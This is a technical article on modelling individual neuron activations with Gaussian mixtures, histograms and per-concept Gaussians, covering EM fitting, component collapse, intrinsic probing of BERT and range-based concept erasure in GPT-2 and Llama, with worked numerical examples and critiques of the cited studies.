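Researchers fitted densities to individual neurons of image classifiers before the debate about language models began. They fitted a separate concept-conditioned density to each neuron for each class of images. Stano, Benesova and Marták (2020) modelled each density as a mixture of two Gaussians in *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis*. A year later, Merlo and colleagues chose histograms over mixtures.

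### Six numbers per neuron

Stano and colleagues wanted to help doctors check a network's diagnosis by showing them known scans that the network had processed similarly. Their network had six three-dimensional convolutional layers with eight filters each, then a layer of 128 units and a two-way output. A convolutional layer applies each filter at many positions in the scan, and Stano and colleagues treated every position in every filter's output as a separate neuron. This is reasonable for their data because they had aligned all the scans to an anatomical atlas, so each position falls on roughly the same part of every brain.

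The scans, all of cognitively normal people, came from TADPOLE, a dataset for research on Alzheimer's disease. Stano and colleagues added artificial textures, such as chessboards and spheres, to chosen brain areas and trained the network to sort the resulting images into two classes of 361. Each class contained two subgroups in one experiment and four in another. Within a class, each subgroup had a different texture and brain area. The network was trained only on the class labels, so the known subgroups could be used to test whether the method recovered them.

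They passed the training images of one class through the network, made a histogram of each neuron's activations and fitted a two-component mixture to it. They chose two components because the histograms they examined had at most two modes. Each fit reduces a histogram to six numbers: a weight, a mean and a variance for each component.

### The EM algorithm

Unlike a single Gaussian, a mixture has no direct formula for its maximum likelihood fit, because the best mean for a component depends on which points belong to it, and which points belong to it depends on its mean. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Stano and colleagues used, deals with this by alternating between the two problems:

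1. Choose starting values for the weights πₖ, means μₖ and variances σₖ².
2. In the E-step, hold these values fixed and compute the responsibility rᵢₖ of each component k for each data point xᵢ.
3. In the M-step, hold the responsibilities fixed and update the components, counting each point in proportion to its responsibility: Nₖ = Σᵢ rᵢₖ, πₖ = Nₖ / N, μₖ = (1/Nₖ) · Σᵢ rᵢₖ xᵢ, σₖ² = (1/Nₖ) · Σᵢ rᵢₖ (xᵢ − μₖ)².
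4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising. No iteration can lower it.

Suppose a neuron's activations on four images are 0, 0.5, 1.8 and 2.2, and EM starts with means of 0 and 2, variances of 1 and equal weights. The E-step gives these responsibilities:

| Activation | Component starting at 0 | Component starting at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1.8 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
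| 2.2 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Total | 1.86 | 2.14 |

The M-step then gives the new means:

μ₁ = (0.88 · 0 + 0.73 · 0.5 + 0.17 · 1.8 + 0.08 · 2.2) / 1.86 ≈ 0.46

μ₂ = (0.12 · 0 + 0.27 · 0.5 + 0.83 · 1.8 + 0.92 · 2.2) / 2.14 ≈ 1.71

The new weights are 0.47 and 0.53, and the new variances are 0.40 and 0.45. The log-likelihood, which is the sum of the log densities at the four points, rises from −5.90 to −4.92.

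The means moved towards each other because each component still had some responsibility for the other's points. But the variances also shrank, so the next E-step divides the points more sharply. After a few more iterations, the means settle at 0.25 and 2.00, the averages of the two pairs, with a log-likelihood of −2.46.

### From mixtures to a binary code

Stano and colleagues used the fitted mixtures to turn each scan into a string of bits, with one bit for each of a neuron's two components. A bit is 1 if its component counts as relevant and the activation lies between that component's μ − σ² and μ + σ².

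This interval uses the variance where one would expect the standard deviation, which makes the code depend on the scale of the activations. A component with a standard deviation of 2 has an interval of ±4, which contains 95% of its values. A component with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an interval of ±0.01, which contains only 8%. Responsibilities, by contrast, stay the same when all the activations are multiplied by a constant.

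A component counts as relevant if the peak of its Gaussian, 1/(σ√(2π)), is higher than a chosen multiple of the average peak over all components of all neurons. This peak doesn't depend on the component's weight, so the rule favours narrow components even if they describe very few activations. Narrow components are also the ones whose intervals contain the smallest share of their own values.

The method explains a prediction by retrieving the training scans whose codes differ from the new scan's code in the fewest bits. Stano and colleagues scored the retrieved scans by whether they came from the right subgroup, with a weight of 1/2 for the nearest scan, 1/4 for the next, and so on. Picking scans at random from the right class would score about 0.5 if the class had two equally large subgroups and 0.25 if it had four. The table gives the average scores for the two classes.

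| Convolutional layer | Two subgroups per class | Four subgroups per class |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.94 and 0.89 | 0.48 and 0.42 |
| Fourth | 0.92 and 0.88 | 0.65 and 0.56 |
| Sixth | 0.94 and 0.87 | 0.71 and 0.69 |

All the scores are well above chance. Stano and colleagues conclude that deeper layers work better. This is true with four subgroups but not with two, where the second layer scored highest in both classes. They did not try a simpler code, such as one Gaussian per neuron, or compare the raw activations directly. The scores therefore show that the activations carry information about the subgroups, but not whether the mixtures helped to extract it.

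They attribute the weaker results to the network itself. They took one sample image from each subgroup and applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back to the parts of the image it depended on. Subgroups whose texture mattered to the prediction formed clearer clusters in the binary codes. This fits their explanation, but one image per subgroup is weak evidence.

### When a component collapses

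The likelihood of a Gaussian mixture has no maximum. In the example with four activations, we can center one component on the activation 0, with a weight of 1/4, and fit the other to the remaining three points. If the first component has a standard deviation of 0.01, the log-likelihood is −1.85, which is higher than the −2.46 of the sensible fit. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.001 raises the log-likelihood to 0.45, and each further tenfold reduction adds another 2.3. *Mixture-Models* (2024), a paper on a software library for clustering, states that a true maximum likelihood estimate does not exist for ordinary Gaussian mixtures.

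In practice, EM often converges to a sensible local maximum before it reaches a collapsed solution. But *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) cites a result by Biernacki and Chrétien that EM converges to a collapsed solution extremely fast once its parameters are close to it.

The zeros of a ReLU neuron make collapse much more likely because many data points have exactly the same value. Suppose 500 of a neuron's 1,000 activations are zero, and one component sits on the zeros while the other covers the positive values. Reducing the first component's standard deviation tenfold then adds 2.3 to the log-likelihood for every zero, or about 1,150 in total, and barely lowers the log-likelihood of the positive activations. EM also narrows this component by itself. The zeros add nothing to the variance of a component centred on them, so its variance comes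 only from the positive activations that it partly accounts for. As the component narrows, its responsibility for those activations falls, which reduces its variance further.

Statisticians prevent collapse by restricting the variances. *Multivariate Density Modeling for Retirement Finance* (2017) limits the ratio between them so that no single variance can become too small. *Inference for Multivariate Normal Mixtures* (2008) adds a penalty to the likelihood, and this guarantees that EM will not collapse. In its simulations without the penalty, EM collapsed more often when the components were further apart, as researchers looking for separate modes hope they will be.

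Software often uses a small constant for the same purpose. In pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gmm*, which fits one Gaussian per class to detect unusual inputs, the default is 10⁻⁶. If a ReLU neuron's variances cannot fall below that value, the component on the zeros has a standard deviation of 0.001 and, if its weight is one half, a peak about 200 high. The fit no longer diverges, but the constant determines the height of the peak, not the neuron's activations. Modelling the zeros separately avoids this.

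The network that Stano and colleagues used was less prone to this problem because its LeakyReLU nonlinearity multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. A single collapsed component would still distort their relevance rule. If 999 components have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 0.001, that one doubles the average peak height and therefore the threshold for all the others.

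### Fits that depend on the starting point

Even without collapse, EM can reach different solutions from different starting values. *Maximum Likelihood Estimates for Gaussian Mixtures Are Transcendental* (2015) gives an example with 14 numbers in seven close pairs (1 and 1.2, 2 and 2.2, up to 7 and 7.2). A mixture of two Gaussians has at least seven solutions on these data, each with the mean of one component inside a different pair. EM can reach each solution if its starting values assign that pair to one component and the remaining 12 numbers to the other.

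The usual precaution is to run EM from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. This can select a worse fit, because a solution that places a narrow component on a few points that happen to lie close together also has a high likelihood. Statisticians call such a solution spurious and can spot it by looking at the fit, but nobody can look at the fits for a hundred thousand neurons.

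EM also can't separate the two components if they start with the same mean and variance. Each component's responsibility for every activation then equals its weight, so every M-step gives both components the same mean and variance. On the four activations above, both means would move to the overall average, 1.125, and stay there.

### Two components from one skewed peak

Fitting a two-component mixture produces two components whatever the shape of the data. When the data have a single skewed peak, one component typically covers the peak and the other covers the long tail.

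LeakyReLU produces this shape from a Gaussian input. Suppose a neuron's input is a standard Gaussian and the nonlinearity multiplies negative inputs by 0.1. Half of the activations then fall in a narrow band just below zero, averaging −0.08, and the other half spread out above zero, averaging 0.80. The true density has one peak, at zero, and falls steadily on the positive side.

A two-component fit puts a narrow component near −0.08 and a wide one near 0.8. The fitted density therefore has a second peak at about 0.8 and a valley at about 0.2, neither of which exists in the true density. The two components reflect the bend in the nonlinearity at zero rather than two states of the neuron.

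Two components can also be too few. If a neuron has three groups of activations, the mixture has to merge two of them. *When Not to Classify* (2017), an earlier paper on detecting attacks against image classifiers, used the Bayesian information criterion to choose the number of components for each mixture. Dirichlet process mixtures don't require the number to be fixed in advance. *When Not to Classify* also tried mixtures of log-normal distributions, which are skewed and so may need fewer components to fit a skewed peak, but they cannot represent exact zeros because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

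### Histograms for skewed neurons

Merlo and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 small images of clothing in ten classes, and trained on 60,000 of them. They found that ReLU activations were highly skewed and mostly zero, and gave this as their reason for preferring histograms to mixtures. Their tests had also ruled out a single Gaussian, but that alone doesn't rule out mixtures, since data from two well-separated Gaussians would fail the same tests.

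A histogram has no component that can collapse, and it can follow a skewed shape without splitting it into parts. The zeros still affect it. If the bins start at zero and are one standard deviation wide, the lowest bin contains both the zeros and all positive activations up to one standard deviation. If a neuron is zero on every training image of a class, its standard deviation is zero, so the bin width would also be zero and needs special treatment.

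Merlo and colleagues wanted to measure how unusual an image is for the class that the network assigns it to. Treating the neurons as independent, they added up the negative log probabilities of their bins:

distance = −Σ over neurons i, log pᵢ(bin containing the activation of neuron i).

They gave empty bins a very small probability instead of zero, because otherwise a single activation in one of them would make the distance infinite. That probability affects the results, since it sets the penalty for every activation outside the range seen in training.

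They compared the training and test images with two sets of unusual ones: images of random pixels, and training images rotated until the network misclassified them. The table gives the lowest and highest average distance among the classes.

| Images | Lowest class average | Highest class average |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 437 | 595 |
| Test | 457 | 633 |
| Random pixels | 1,180 | 2,658 |
| Rotated until misclassified | 642 | 1,673 |

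In all eight classes to which the network assigned random images, these were easy to separate from the training images. The rotated images were harder to separate. Merlo and colleagues measured the overlap with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a value from one group exceeds a value from the other, minus the probability of the reverse. It is 0 for identical distributions and ±1 when there is no overlap. Between training and rotated images, it ranged from −0.994 in one class to −0.256 in another, where many misclassified images had ordinary distances.

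Merlo and colleagues also conclude that training and test images have similar distances. They base this on the p-values from their tests, which they describe as relatively large, but at least six of the ten are below their own threshold of 0.005. Cliff's delta supports the conclusion better, since it never exceeds 0.14 in magnitude. Slightly larger distances for test images are expected because the histograms were built from the training images.

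### Why the two studies chose differently

The two studies used different density estimates largely because they had different purposes. Stano and colleagues needed a short code for each activation, and the components of a mixture provide ready-made categories. Merlo and colleagues needed only a probability for each activation, which any density estimate can supply. Their ReLU neurons also produced exact zeros, which LeakyReLU largely avoids. They had about 6,000 training images per class, enough to fill a histogram, while Stano and colleagues had fewer than 361.

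Neither study tested the other's estimator. Merlo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare histograms with mixtures, and suggest that the two may be alternatives. They were referring to the mixtures of Zheng and Hong (2018), whose *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Modeling the Intrinsic Properties* fits one multivariate mixture per class to the joint activations of fully connected layers, which keeps the dependence between neurons. Zheng and Hong left out convolutional layers because activations there depend on position. Stano and colleagues avoided this problem by aligning their scans.

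Zheng and Hong used their mixtures to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. On Fashion-MNIST, the mixtures detected one common type of attack with an AUC of 0.93 when the alterations were small and 0.985 when they were large. The AUC is the probability that an altered image gets a lower likelihood than a natural one. So Gaussian mixtures can be useful on the same image set, even if they fit the distributions of individual neurons' activations poorly. The studies used different networks and different unusual images, so we cannot tell from their figures which estimator is better.

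### The cost of fitting a whole layer

In one EM iteration for one neuron, the E-step evaluates K Gaussian densities at each of N data points, and the M-step computes a few weighted sums over the same points, so the amount of computation is proportional to N·K. A layer with M neurons requires M times as much computation, and each neuron can be fitted independently of the others.

For 100,000 neurons, 600 images and two components, one EM iteration takes 120 million density evaluations, which is little work for a modern computer. The six numbers per neuron and class take little storage, and the binary codes take two bits per neuron and image, compared with 32 for the raw activations. For a language-model layer with 4,096 neurons and a million tokens, one iteration takes about 8 billion evaluations, so a hundred iterations are still feasible on a single GPU. Running EM from ten starting points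 multiplies the computation by ten. A histogram needs only two passes over the data, one to find the bin widths and one to count.

Fitting the joint density of the layer takes much more computation. With full covariance matrices, each iteration takes on the order of N·K·d² operations for d coordinates, because every point contributes to every entry of each matrix. For the same layer and tokens, that is about 34 trillion operations per iteration, plus the operations needed to invert the matrices.

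### Mixtures that are part of the calculation

Some work on neural networks also uses Gaussian mixtures without fitting them to recorded activations. In *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) describe a network's possible inputs with a mixture and calculate how each linear layer moves and stretches the mixture's components, so far only in toy examples.

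Ali (2025), in *uGMM-NN*, builds mixtures into the network itself. An ordinary neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinearity. Each of Ali's neurons instead has one Gaussian component for every input and outputs the log density

log P(y) = log Σₖ πₖ · N(y | μₖ, σₖ²).

The neuron's parameters are its weights, means and variances, so a neuron with n inputs has 3n parameters, compared with n + 1 for an ordinary neuron. Ali trained the network for image classification using backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters to reduce its errors, rather than EM.

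The formula contains a "latent variable" y but no inputs, so it is unclear how the inputs are used. Ali describes the calculation as evaluating each input under the mixture, which suggests that the k-th input replaces y in the k-th component. If so, the sum combines densities of different variables, and the output is not the log density of any one of them.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network classified 97.74% of test images correctly, compared with 98.21% for an ordinary network with the same layer sizes. The ordinary network made 47 fewer errors on the 10,000 images with about a third as many parameters. Both networks classified every flower correctly in Iris, a set of only 150. Ali argues that the components make each neuron interpretable because they show how it divides its inputs, but the experiments measure only accuracy.

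The parameters of one of these neurons define how it responds to its inputs, while a mixture fitted to an existing neuron describes how often each output occurs on a particular dataset. A neuron with several well-separated components may still have an output distribution with a single peak, if most of its inputs fall near one component. To find the distribution of its outputs, a researcher would have to record them over many images and fit a density, as for an ordinary neuron.

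## One Gaussian per concept: probes and activation ranges

A single Gaussian describes a ReLU neuron badly because many of the neuron's activations are exactly zero. The coordinates of a language model's hidden state don't have this excess of zeros, and researchers have fitted them with one Gaussian per concept. They group the activations by a label, such as "past tense" or "sports news", and fit a Gaussian to each group. They use the Gaussians to find neurons that carry information about the label, or to edit a neuron only when its activation looks typical of one concept. In both kinds of work, "neuron" means one coordinate of a hidden-state or word vector.

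### A probe made of Gaussians

A probe is a small model that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, built one for grammatical attributes such as tense, number and case. For each value v of an attribute (present or past, in the case of tense), they took the vectors h of all words with that value and fitted a Gaussian:

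p(h | v) = N(h | μᵥ, Σᵥ).

They also estimated how common each value is, p(v). Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a value for a new word:

p(v | h) = p(v) · N(h | μᵥ, Σᵥ) / Σᵤ p(u) · N(h | μᵤ, Σᵤ),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all values u. This is the formula for responsibilities in a Gaussian mixture. The labels already assign each training word to a component, so the fit doesn't need the EM algorithm.

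Statisticians call this model quadratic discriminant analysis. Each value has its own covariance matrix, so the boundary between two values can be a curve, such as an ellipse or a parabola, while a linear probe's boundary is always straight. The Gaussian probe could separate French from code in the X-shaped example, where the two groups have the same mean and differ only in their correlation.

### One fit for every subset of neurons

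Torroba Hennigen and colleagues wanted to know how few neurons suffice to predict an attribute, and which ones. This requires scoring many subsets of neurons, and most probes must be trained separately for each subset. A Gaussian needs to be fitted only once, because the Gaussian for any subset C consists of the entries of μ and the rows and columns of Σ that belong to C.

To see why, write the Gaussian vector as h = μ + A·z, where z is a vector of independent standard Gaussians and A is a matrix with AAᵀ = Σ. Dropping the neurons outside C removes their rows from A and leaves

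h_C = μ_C + A_C·z.

The remaining neurons are still weighted sums of the same independent Gaussians, so they are jointly Gaussian. Their mean is μ_C, and their covariance is A_C·A_Cᵀ, the block of Σ = AAᵀ formed by the rows and columns in C.

Suppose three neurons have means 1, 4 and 2, variances 2, 1 and 3, and a covariance of 0.1 between the first and third. The Gaussian for just the first and third neurons has means 1 and 2, variances 2 and 3, and covariance 0.1, so we can get it by dropping the second neuron's values. We can't get a smaller linear probe by dropping weights in the same way, because the best weight for one neuron depends on which other neurons the probe includes.

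### Greedy selection

BERT, the language model in this study, has 768 neurons per layer, which makes about 10⁷⁹ possible sets of 50. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore chose neurons greedily, first picking the neuron that gave the correct values of held-out words the highest log-likelihood, then the one that worked best with the first, and so on up to 50. This requires scoring 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 subsets per attribute. Training a neural network for each subset would be impractical, but with Gaussians all the experiments took less than three days on one GPU.

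A greedy search can miss neurons that are informative only in combination. In the French-and-code example, neither coordinate helps on its own, so the search would skip both if any other neuron gave a small gain.

### The prior

A Gaussian over all 768 BERT neurons has 296,064 parameters for each value of an attribute, and some values are rare. The Irish training data contain only 177 plural words. Their activations span at most 176 directions around their mean, so the sample covariance matrix has zero variance in every other direction. The matrix therefore has no inverse, and the Gaussian density is undefined.

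Torroba Hennigen and colleagues dealt with this by placing a prior on the mean and covariance, called a Gaussian–inverse-Wishart distribution. They then used the most probable parameters given both the prior and the data. For N words in d dimensions, with sample mean h̄, these are

μ* = (k₀μ₀ + N·h̄) / (k₀ + N)

Σ* = (Λ₀ + S + (N·k₀ / (N + k₀)) · (h̄ − μ₀)(h̄ − μ₀)ᵀ) / (N + ν₀ + d + 2).

S is N times the sample covariance matrix, μ₀ is the prior estimate of the mean, and k₀ is the number of words that estimate counts for. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues set μ₀ to the sample mean, k₀ to 0.01, ν₀ to d + 2, and Λ₀ to the sample covariance with its off-diagonal entries set to zero. Λ₀ adds a positive amount to every neuron's variance, so Σ* is invertible however few words there are.

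These settings also shrink the variances. For BERT, the variance estimate divides a sum that grows with N by N + 1,540. In Irish, the fitted variances are therefore about 10% of the sample variances for plural words and 43% for the 1,181 singular words. A plural word one sample standard deviation from the plural mean is 3.1 fitted standard deviations away. English has over 8,000 training words for each tense, so its fitted variances are about 85% of the sample variances. The Gaussians for rare values are much too narrow, which can make the probe's probabilities too extreme.

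### Results in 36 languages

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues studied 36 languages, comparing the last layer of a multilingual BERT with fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector of 300 numbers. They fitted the Gaussians on training data, selected neurons on validation data and measured performance on test data. They left out values with fewer than 100 different words in any of the three sets.

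They measured performance by mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about an attribute V that comes from seeing the activations H:

MI(V; H) ≥ H(V) + average over test words of log₂ p(v | h).

Here H(V) is the entropy of the attribute in bits, and p(v | h) is the probability the probe assigns to the correct value. An imperfect probe underestimates the information, so the right-hand side is a lower bound, apart from sampling error. Dividing by H(V) normalises the result to a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy can be misleading, as in Latin, where the probe was correct slightly more than 65% of the time but the normalised information was roughly zero, because always guessing the most common value would score 65%.

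With two coordinates, fastText averaged 0.306 on this scale, about twice BERT's average. With 50, it led by only 0.053. Roughly 10 coordinates were enough for any attribute in fastText, and about 35 in BERT. Some attributes needed fewer. For example, two BERT neurons largely separate the English present tense from the past. Grammatical information is therefore concentrated in a small part of both representations, more strongly in fastText.

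Adding a neuron cannot lower the true mutual information, but the estimates often fell after a certain number of neurons. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore reported the highest estimate from any subset of the chosen neurons. They attributed the decline to neurons whose activations are not Gaussian. In fastText, for example, two coordinates carry information about grammatical number in Portuguese but do not look jointly Gaussian. The Gaussian probe did not favour this pair, and the researchers found it only with a mixture of a Gaussian and a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.

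*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) supports this explanation. Its probes, which share one set of parameters across all subsets of neurons, far outperformed the Gaussian probe once the subsets became large. The differences were smaller in accuracy, which doesn't measure how confident a prediction is. But variances that are too small would also damage the probabilities more than the accuracy. The falling estimates show that the fitted Gaussians are wrong, and the cause could be the shape of the activations, the prior or too little data.

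### Whether the chosen neurons matter

A probe can find neurons that predict an attribute even if the network doesn't use them. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested this by editing the neurons that each of three methods ranked highest. The Gaussian ranking had scored well in probing experiments, but edits based on it usually changed the attribute less than edits based on a linear probe. Probeless, which compares a neuron's mean activations for different values of the attribute, gave the best ranking in most cases. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the Gaussian probe's good scores may come from its classifier's ability to memorise, rather than from its choice of neurons.

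In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compared six methods by how much they agree. For each part of speech, they listed each method's top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in three layers of BERT. They measured the overlap between two methods as the share of neurons on either list that appear on both, then averaged each method's overlap with the other five.

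| Method | How it ranks neurons | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | Difference between mean activations | 0.269 |
| Elastic net | Weights of a linear classifier, mixed penalty | 0.258 |
| Lasso | The same, with a penalty that favours few neurons | 0.240 |
| Ridge | The same, with a penalty that spreads the weights | 0.177 |
| IoU | How often high activation coincides with the concept | 0.156 |
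| Gaussian | Greedy selection | 0.086 |
| Random list | | 0.021 |

The Gaussian probe agreed with the other methods more than a random list did, but less than any other method. Fan and colleagues recommend further investigation before anyone relies on it. They acknowledge that a majority of similar methods can skew a vote, and three of the six methods are linear classifiers that differ only in their penalty.

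Greedy selection would rank neurons differently from the other methods even if it worked perfectly. If two neurons carry the same information, Probeless ranks both highly, while a greedy search picks one and then looks for neurons that add new information. Low agreement is therefore weaker evidence against the Gaussian probe than Antverg and Belinkov's editing experiments.

### From a Gaussian to a range

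Haider and colleagues, in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, use the same kind of Gaussian in a simpler form. Their method, NeuronLens, ignores covariances and describes each neuron by its mean μ and standard deviation σ on the inputs that carry a concept. It assigns the concept the range

[μ − τσ, μ + τσ],

with τ = 2.5, which would contain 98.8% of a Gaussian's values. To erase the concept, NeuronLens sets a neuron to zero whenever its activation falls inside the range and otherwise leaves it alone. The method needs one pass over the labelled data and stores two numbers per neuron and concept.

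The motivation is polysemanticity. If a neuron's activations fall in a different range for each of its concepts, editing one range should leave the others intact. Haider and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic if its mean absolute activation ranks in the top 30% for more than one concept. In GPT-2, more than 60% of the top-ranked neurons were the same for positive and negative film reviews. This criterion would also include an outlier coordinate that takes the same extreme value for every input and so distinguishes no concepts.

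### Erasing a concept

The main experiments used BERT and GPT-2 models fine-tuned to classify text, and Llama-3.2-3B, which received a few examples in its prompt instead. The datasets were AG-News (four news topics), Emotions (six emotions) and DBPedia-14 (14 kinds of encyclopedia entry). Haider and colleagues edited the neurons in the penultimate layer with the largest mean absolute activations for the target concept (half of the layer in BERT and GPT-2, 30% in Llama). The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they always set these neurons to zero ("whole") or did so only when the activation fell inside the range.

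| Model and dataset | Target, whole | Target, range | Others, whole | Others, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG-News | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| BERT, Emotions | −29.1 | −27.9 | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| BERT, DBPedia-14 | −2.8 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2, AG-News | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | −73.5 | −73.7 | −10.3 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
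| Llama, AG-News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

The ranges removed the target concept almost as thoroughly as zeroing whole neurons did. In GPT-2, they did much less harm to the other concepts, although the model's average confidence on the other AG-News topics fell slightly more with ranges. In BERT, even zeroing whole neurons did not harm the other concepts. In Llama, the other concepts still lost 48% to 72% of their original accuracy with ranges, so the edit was far from selective.

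Results on Llama were better for narrower concepts. For six sets of pronouns, such as "she" or "they" and "them", Haider and colleagues selected the 20% of neurons that Probeless ranked highest. On average, scores on the target pronouns fell 73 points whether they zeroed whole neurons or only the activations within a range. Scores on the other pronouns fell 24 points with whole neurons and only 6 with ranges.

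Editing ranges also did less damage to the model's performance on ordinary text. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 7.0 to between 11.6 and 12.8 when whole neurons were set to zero, but only to about 8 when ranges were edited. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, was 53% before editing, 51% to 53% after editing whole neurons, and 53% to 54% after editing ranges. The scores for individual concepts change in steps of 0.5 points, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. The standard error of each score would then be about 3.5 points, so the MMLU differences may be due to chance.

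Setting neurons to zero is a crude edit, and Haider and colleagues also tried a gentler one. Inside the range, it multiplies the activation x by

a(x) = 0.5 · |x − μ| / (2.5σ),

so a value at the concept's mean becomes zero and a value at the edge of the range is halved. Across the 14 DBPedia concepts in Llama, this cost the target 69 points on average and the others 19, compared with about 99 and 66 for zeroing inside the range. It erases less but is more selective.

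A comparison with steering is less favourable to ranges. To steer Llama away from each AG-News topic, Haider and colleagues computed the difference between its mean activation vector on that topic and on the others, then subtracted twice this difference at a middle layer. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions. They compared it with applying ranges with τ = 1 to all neurons. Steering almost completely removed three of the four topics. For two of these, it reduced performance on the other topics by only 1 and 3 points, while ranges reduced it by 34 and 39. On the remaining topic, steering had almost no effect, while ranges reduced performance by 95 points. Steering raised perplexity by 0.9 to 1.4, and ranges raised it by 0.6 to 0.7.

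### The evidence for a Gaussian shape

Haider and colleagues argue that the activations for each concept are approximately Gaussian. For Llama, they report an average skewness within 0.01 of zero on all five datasets, and an average kurtosis between 3.16 and 3.99. But a logistic distribution also has zero skewness, and the upper end of the kurtosis range is closer to the logistic distribution's 4.2 than to the Gaussian's 3.

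Averages over neurons can also hide the shapes of individual activation distributions. If half of the neurons had a skewness of +1 and half had −1, the average would be zero even though no neuron's distribution was symmetric. Similarly, neurons with two modes tend to have low kurtosis, so they can offset heavy-tailed neurons in the average kurtosis.

Their third piece of evidence does look at each neuron separately. They rescale its activations for a concept to mean 0 and variance 1 and compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

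D = max over x of |F(x) − Φ(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of activations at or below x and Φ(x) is the corresponding share for a standard Gaussian. They count the neuron as practically normal if D is at most 0.1. By this standard, 91% of Llama's neurons pass on DBPedia-14 and more than 99.8% pass on the other four datasets.

Haider and colleagues chose a fixed threshold because a conventional test is too strict for real data. They collected 2,000 texts per class for Llama, and with that many activations the conventional test would reject a Gaussian at a gap of about 0.02. That is a good reason not to use the conventional test, but their threshold of 0.1 is so lenient that distributions with two clear modes pass.

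Take an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at −0.8 and +0.8, both with standard deviation 0.6. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so it needs no rescaling. The centres are 2.67 standard deviations apart, which is more than the two needed for separate peaks, and the density at zero is about 20% lower than at the peaks. The gap from a standard Gaussian is largest near x = 0.6:

F(0.6) = ½ · (Φ(1.4/0.6) + Φ(−0.2/0.6)) = ½ · (0.990 + 0.369) = 0.680

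Φ(0.6) = 0.726.

D is therefore about 0.046, less than half of the threshold. The neuron with equal modes at 1 and 5 has a much deeper valley, but it also passes, barely. In a finite sample, random variation could push its D over the threshold.

| Distribution | Largest gap D | Share within 2.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 98.8% |
| Logistic | 0.023 | 97.9% |
| Modes at −0.8 and +0.8 | 0.046 | 99.8% |
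| Uniform | 0.057 | 100% |
| Laplace | 0.062 | 97.1% |
| Modes at 1 and 5 | 0.099 | over 99.9% |

The average skewness and kurtosis would not reveal such neurons either. The mixture with modes at ±0.8 has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 2.18. If a third of Llama's neurons had this shape and the rest had an average kurtosis of 4.0, the overall average would be 3.39, close to the 3.41 reported for AG-News. These statistics therefore cannot rule out that many neurons have two modes for one concept, though nothing suggests that they do, and kernel density plots of a few neurons look roughly Gaussian.

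### What the edit requires

NeuronLens doesn't need Gaussian activations. Its range covers at least 97% of every distribution in the table, and by Chebyshev's inequality it covers at least 84% of any distribution. Haider and colleagues varied τ for GPT-2 on AG-News and found that accuracy on the target fell from 90% at τ = 0.3 to 61% at τ = 2.4, then hardly changed up to τ = 4.5. They note that this matches a Gaussian, which has few values beyond 2.5 standard deviations, but it also matches every other distribution in the table for the same reason.

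The edit works if most activations for the target concept fall inside the range and most activations for other concepts fall outside it. Since the range contains nearly all of the target's activations, zeroing them affects the target almost as much as zeroing the whole neuron. The edit affects other concepts less when more of their activations lie outside the range. The erasure results are therefore evidence that concepts differ in their typical activations, but the results would be much the same if the distributions were logistic or uniform.

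The shape of the distribution matters when a concept's activations have two modes. For the neuron with modes at 1 and 5, the range runs from −2.6 to 8.6. A second concept whose activations cluster tightly around 3 would lie entirely inside that range, even though the first concept rarely produces that value. A density with two components could represent the gap between the modes, which a single mean and standard deviation cannot do.

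NeuronLens also sets each concept's range from that concept's activations alone. If a neuron has the same distribution for every concept, the range contains nearly all of its activations, and the edit is almost the same as zeroing the whole neuron. The probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoids this because it uses Bayes' rule to compare the densities of all the values. If NeuronLens made a similar comparison, it would edit an activation only where the target concept's density is higher than those of the other concepts.

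### Overlap between concepts

A range extending 2.5 standard deviations on each side of the mean protects other concepts only if their activations are far away. The table covers two concepts whose activations are Gaussian with the same standard deviation. Overlap is the area under both density curves.

| Distance between means, in standard deviations | Overlap | Other concept's activations inside the range |
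|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 93% |
| 2 | 32% | 69% |
| 3 | 13% | 31% |
| 4 | 5% | 7% |

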